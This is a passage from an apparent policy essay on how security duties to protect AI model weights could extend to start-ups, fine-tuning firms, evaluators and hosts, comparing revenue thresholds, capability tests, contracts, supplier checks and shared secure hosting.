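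The fines, by contrast, could be too small to deter a start-up. A critical violation would bring a fine of at least $10 million, but Mitch and colleagues would cap a developer's total fines at a share of its yearly revenue, such as 2%. The start-up described earlier, with a very powerful model and $10 million in revenue, would pay at most $200,000, which could easily be less than the cost of the security it had skipped. The regulator could still suspend its training or stop it from releasing models, which a start-up would probably fear more.

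SAFE-AI also applies only to developers. An evaluator or host that had trained no models would owe no duty under it, even if it held the same weights as a developer.

### One standard for everyone, or one minimum

An equivalent standard could reasonably apply to anyone who holds weights that a large developer would have to guard. Applying it to every AI holder would make little sense, since most models are either harmless or already public. EU rules already apply regardless of revenue, but only to developers.

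Another essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, says SL3 is appropriate for current leading models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. The danger is the same if criminals steal the weights from a small firm. The essay also argues that no company should adopt SL5 unilaterally, because less careful rivals would press ahead.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its 2026 scaling policy, which recommends measures for the whole industry that the company says it cannot commit to alone. The recommendations refer to SL4, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog commentary by thezvi. Large developers therefore have a safety reason to support a common standard. They may also have a commercial reason, because it would cost a small competitor more relative to its size.

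The main objection is that this cost might make a small firm close, publish its weights or move abroad. Supporters can reply that firms called small often have large budgets. The start-up with $10 million in revenue spends $1.2 billion a year on AI, so it can afford a security team. A firm with 15 employees and no such backing has a stronger objection, but it could still use a dangerous model on someone else's secure servers. The standard would be harsh only if no such servers were available.

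A baseline duty for all holders would be much easier to introduce. It could include most of SL1 and also require holders to know where every copy is and to report a theft within 72 hours. Mitch and colleagues' lowest tier is the closest existing proposal, apart from their suggestion about SL3.

A baseline like this should cover only unreleased weights and access to restricted models. It would not stop a determined thief, but it could prevent the easiest thefts and give other holders of the same model an early warning.

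### Let the model's abilities decide

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows how a duty triggered by tested capability can work. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already restricting network access and improving the encryption of weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter requirements.

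OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, so the stricter rules had applied for weeks before the final decision. The rules also disrupted work. OpenAI said that a significant number of tasks remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems. A company of OpenAI's size can survive such an interruption, but a start-up with one model might not.

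Many developers support capability triggers in principle. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model-testing organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Google DeepMind's policy recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. In its June framework for legislators, Anthropic (2026) starts with thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but says a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

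Developers write these policies and judge their own compliance with them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Many of the promises used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken them. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a firm with a vague policy might still have good security.

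Some models may also go untested. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points to versions that companies make for internal research, including some with the safeguards removed. A small developer might skip the tests because it cannot afford them or does not want to know the results.

One possible answer, which RAND mentions, is to apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. Developers would then have a reason to test their models, since a good result would release them from the duty. For a small firm, the default could depend on where its model came from. A modified version of a model already rated dangerous would keep that rating until tests showed otherwise. Government institutes that already test models could run these tests for small firms at no charge, although somebody would have to fund the extra work.

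### Make the duty follow the weights

In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group used access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The incident involved use of the model, and there is no report that anyone copied the weights, but a contractor who holds the weights could expose them in much the same way.

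Contracts are the obvious way to impose security duties on smaller holders. A developer would send its weights only to firms that accepted its security terms, and those firms would have to impose the same terms on anyone they passed the weights to. CMMC already works like this for military information. The SL5 task force would also pass its requirements down to subcontractors. Anthropic's framework would go further and require evaluators and others with privileged access to powerful models to protect that access in proportion to the harm its misuse could do.

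A start-up renting cheap storage has little power to dictate security terms in its contract with a cloud company. A contractor with few assets is hardly worth suing, and one that has lost a file may keep quiet. A law could fix most of these problems by setting minimum contract terms and requiring contractors to report thefts directly to the government. But it would not cover a company that trains its own model and keeps it in-house, because that company has no customer or supplier to impose the terms on it.

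### Ask suppliers to check

Another option is to make suppliers check their customers. A cloud company would confirm that a customer met a security standard before renting it enough chips to train a powerful model. A developer would do the same before giving a customer access to a restricted model. The failed Category 3 rule would have put a similar duty on sellers of radioactive sources, at little cost per sale. OpenAI already offers its more permissive hacking models only to cybersecurity workers it has vetted.

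Letting suppliers set the criteria also causes problems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented and set ad hoc by AI companies. A small firm might pass one company's check and fail another's without learning why. The supplier may also be a competitor that would benefit from turning the firm away.

A regulator could write common criteria, allow appeals and keep a register for suppliers to consult. Mitch and colleagues' registration scheme would record where each developer got its computing power, so it could share information with this register. Officials would need to examine the entries, however. If they accepted every application, registration would make a fraudulent AI company look legitimate, as real licences did for GAO's fictitious firms.

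Supplier checks also miss firms that own their chips or need very few of them. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model may never rent enough computing power to trigger a check.

### Use the weights without holding them

Most work with a model does not require a copy of it. RAND notes that users seldom need to read the full weights, and advises companies to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. That advice is about copies inside one company, but it could extend to several companies if small firms sent their questions, data or code to a secure host and received only the results.

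Sharing one hosted copy could greatly reduce the risk of theft. In the earlier example of 21 holders of the same file, bringing all 20 smaller holders down to a 1% yearly risk still left a 19% chance of at least one theft. If those 20 shared a single copy on a host with a 1% risk, only two copies would remain, and the chance would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. This assumes that a thief could not use a stolen user password to get the weights.

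Sharing a host is less clearly better when the firms have different files. Suppose 12 developers each have a 5% yearly chance of losing their own model. The chance that at least one of them does is about 46%, and the expected loss is 0.6 models a year. A shared host with a 1% yearly risk would cut the expected loss to 0.12 models, but a single break-in could take all 12, and the host would be a more attractive target. On expected losses alone, the host is better unless its risk exceeds 5%.

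A start-up may also hesitate to put its main asset on a rival's servers. An evaluator that works on a developer's own machines depends on that developer for access, which could make it less willing to publish an unwelcome result. An independent host would help with both problems, and hardware that hides data even from the host would help further. RAND called that technology promising but immature in 2024, and the SL5 task force still found gaps in commercial chips in 2026.

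Research on a model's internals would also be slower. The task force's design allows this work and fine-tuning inside the protected area, but only with code that has passed tests and been digitally signed. A researcher who changes the code 20 times a day would find that very frustrating. A host for small firms might settle for something closer to SL3 or SL4, at least for models that do not need the highest protection.

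### Should a firm's revenue matter?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made the best-known case for exempting companies with low revenue. It invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in keeping their compliance costs down. Still, some of its criticisms of the alternatives are hard to dismiss.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, point out that several companies often contribute to one model. If one company spends $40 million on the initial training and another spends $10 million refining the result, it is unclear which figure counts for the second company. Their example is a small model that DeepSeek built from a Meta model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 but that all the research behind it cost close to $1 billion, and a cost threshold could apply to either figure.

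Appenzeller and Perault also argue that fixed technical limits become outdated. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were above that size. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company that earns a lot can pay for lawyers and auditors. They would therefore regulate how companies use AI, with a revenue threshold high enough to exempt start-ups.

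A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to decide who can afford paperwork, but a poor way to decide who should guard a dangerous model, because the harm from a theft does not depend on the owner's revenue. Rules about use do not help either, since a thief will ignore them. If the duty depends on who has the weights and what the model can do, there is no need to work out how to divide up training costs, because a model's ability to break into computers can be tested without knowing whether it cost $1,000 or $1 billion.

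A regulator could still use revenue to set fees, decide how much a firm must publish, or give small companies free testing and cheaper places on a secure host. A start-up would then protect its model to the same standard as a larger company would, but pay less of the cost.

### Details that decide whether a tier works

Any tier needs a rule about related companies, or a developer could put its most powerful model in a subsidiary that has no revenue. The American state laws already count revenue across companies under common control. A security rule should also cover shared access, because an employee who can open two companies' weights could steal both, even if the companies have different owners.

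Repeated training runs cause a similar problem. If only the last run counted, a firm could start from a powerful model, add a little training and call the result small. But to count every run, the firm would need figures from other developers, as Appenzeller and Perault complain. A workable compromise would let it use the original developer's published figure, or a regulator's estimate if there is none.

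Security for a new model has to be ready before training ends. Public models have recently trailed the leaders by about four to eight months, so a firm given a year to improve its security might finish after an equally good model was free to download. RAND says some of the highest-level security measures could take years. A small firm could be ready in time by training on a secure host from the start, but building its own facility would probably take too long.

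Thresholds will also need regular revision. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review them at least once a year, with legal safeguards against overreach. The agency should be able to lower a threshold as well as raise it.

Someone must then check compliance. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests licences, pooled funding and, in important cases, random assignment, so that companies cannot choose a lenient evaluator. SAFE-AI would require a yearly audit of every developer between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, which could quickly take up all the available evaluators' time. Small firms would probably wait longest, so the rules should let them keep working while they wait. Each new evaluator with access to model weights would also need security to protect them.

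Finally, the duty should end once the weights, or equivalent ones, are public. A regulator should judge equivalence by the ability that triggered the duty, since a public model may match the holder's model in one ability but not another. GLM-5.3, for example, reportedly matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. The holder should not make this judgment, because it would be tempted to declare equivalence early to save on security costs.

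### The four holders under each design

The table applies the designs to the four invented holders described earlier: the start-up with a powerful model and little revenue, the firm that fine-tuned an open model, the outside evaluator, and the host that stores weights for a dozen AI companies. All four currently have few security duties under American AI law.

| Design | Start-up | Fine-tuning firm | Evaluator | Host |
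|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent standard | Full security | Full security if its version is dangerous | Full security if it has a copy | Full security for dangerous models |
| Baseline | Basic controls and theft reports | The same, for its own version | The same | The same |
| Tested capability | Depends on tests, with security by default until then | Depends on tests of its own version | Same level as the model it receives, if the law covers more than developers | Same level as the most dangerous model it stores, under the same condition |
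| Contract | No duty for a model kept in-house | Probably none | The developer's terms | Each customer's terms |
| Supplier checks | A check when it rents chips | Probably none | A check before it gets access | It checks its own customers |
| Shared hosting | Trains and keeps its model on a secure host | Keeps its version there | Works there without a copy | Becomes a secure host or gives up dangerous files |

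The designs differ least on the evaluator. It gets the weights from a developer that already has to protect them, so the developer can require the right standard by contract. The evaluator may not need its own copy if it works on a secure server. If Anthropic's proposal became law, the evaluator would have to maintain suitable security even if the developer forgot to ask for it.

For the start-up, the choice of design matters much more. A revenue threshold exempts it and a contract never applies, but a capability test would probably require strong security. A supplier check could also cover it, because training a model of that size takes a very large number of chips.

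A host that stores models for several customers needs its own security duty. If it relies on contracts, a dozen different standards may apply to files on the same system, and an intruder will look for the weakest. A simple rule would require the host to protect the whole system to the highest standard that any stored model requires, or to keep that model on separate, better-protected machines. Customers would have to tell the host each model's rating so that it knows which standard applies.

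The fine-tuning firm is the hardest to classify. Under SAFE-AI, its model would be in the middle tier if the original training counted, and exactly on the boundary with the lowest tier if only the firm's own 10^23 FLOP counted. Neither result is a good measure of the danger, which depends on what the extra training added to the public model. Only a test can determine that, and the firm currently has no legal duty to run one.
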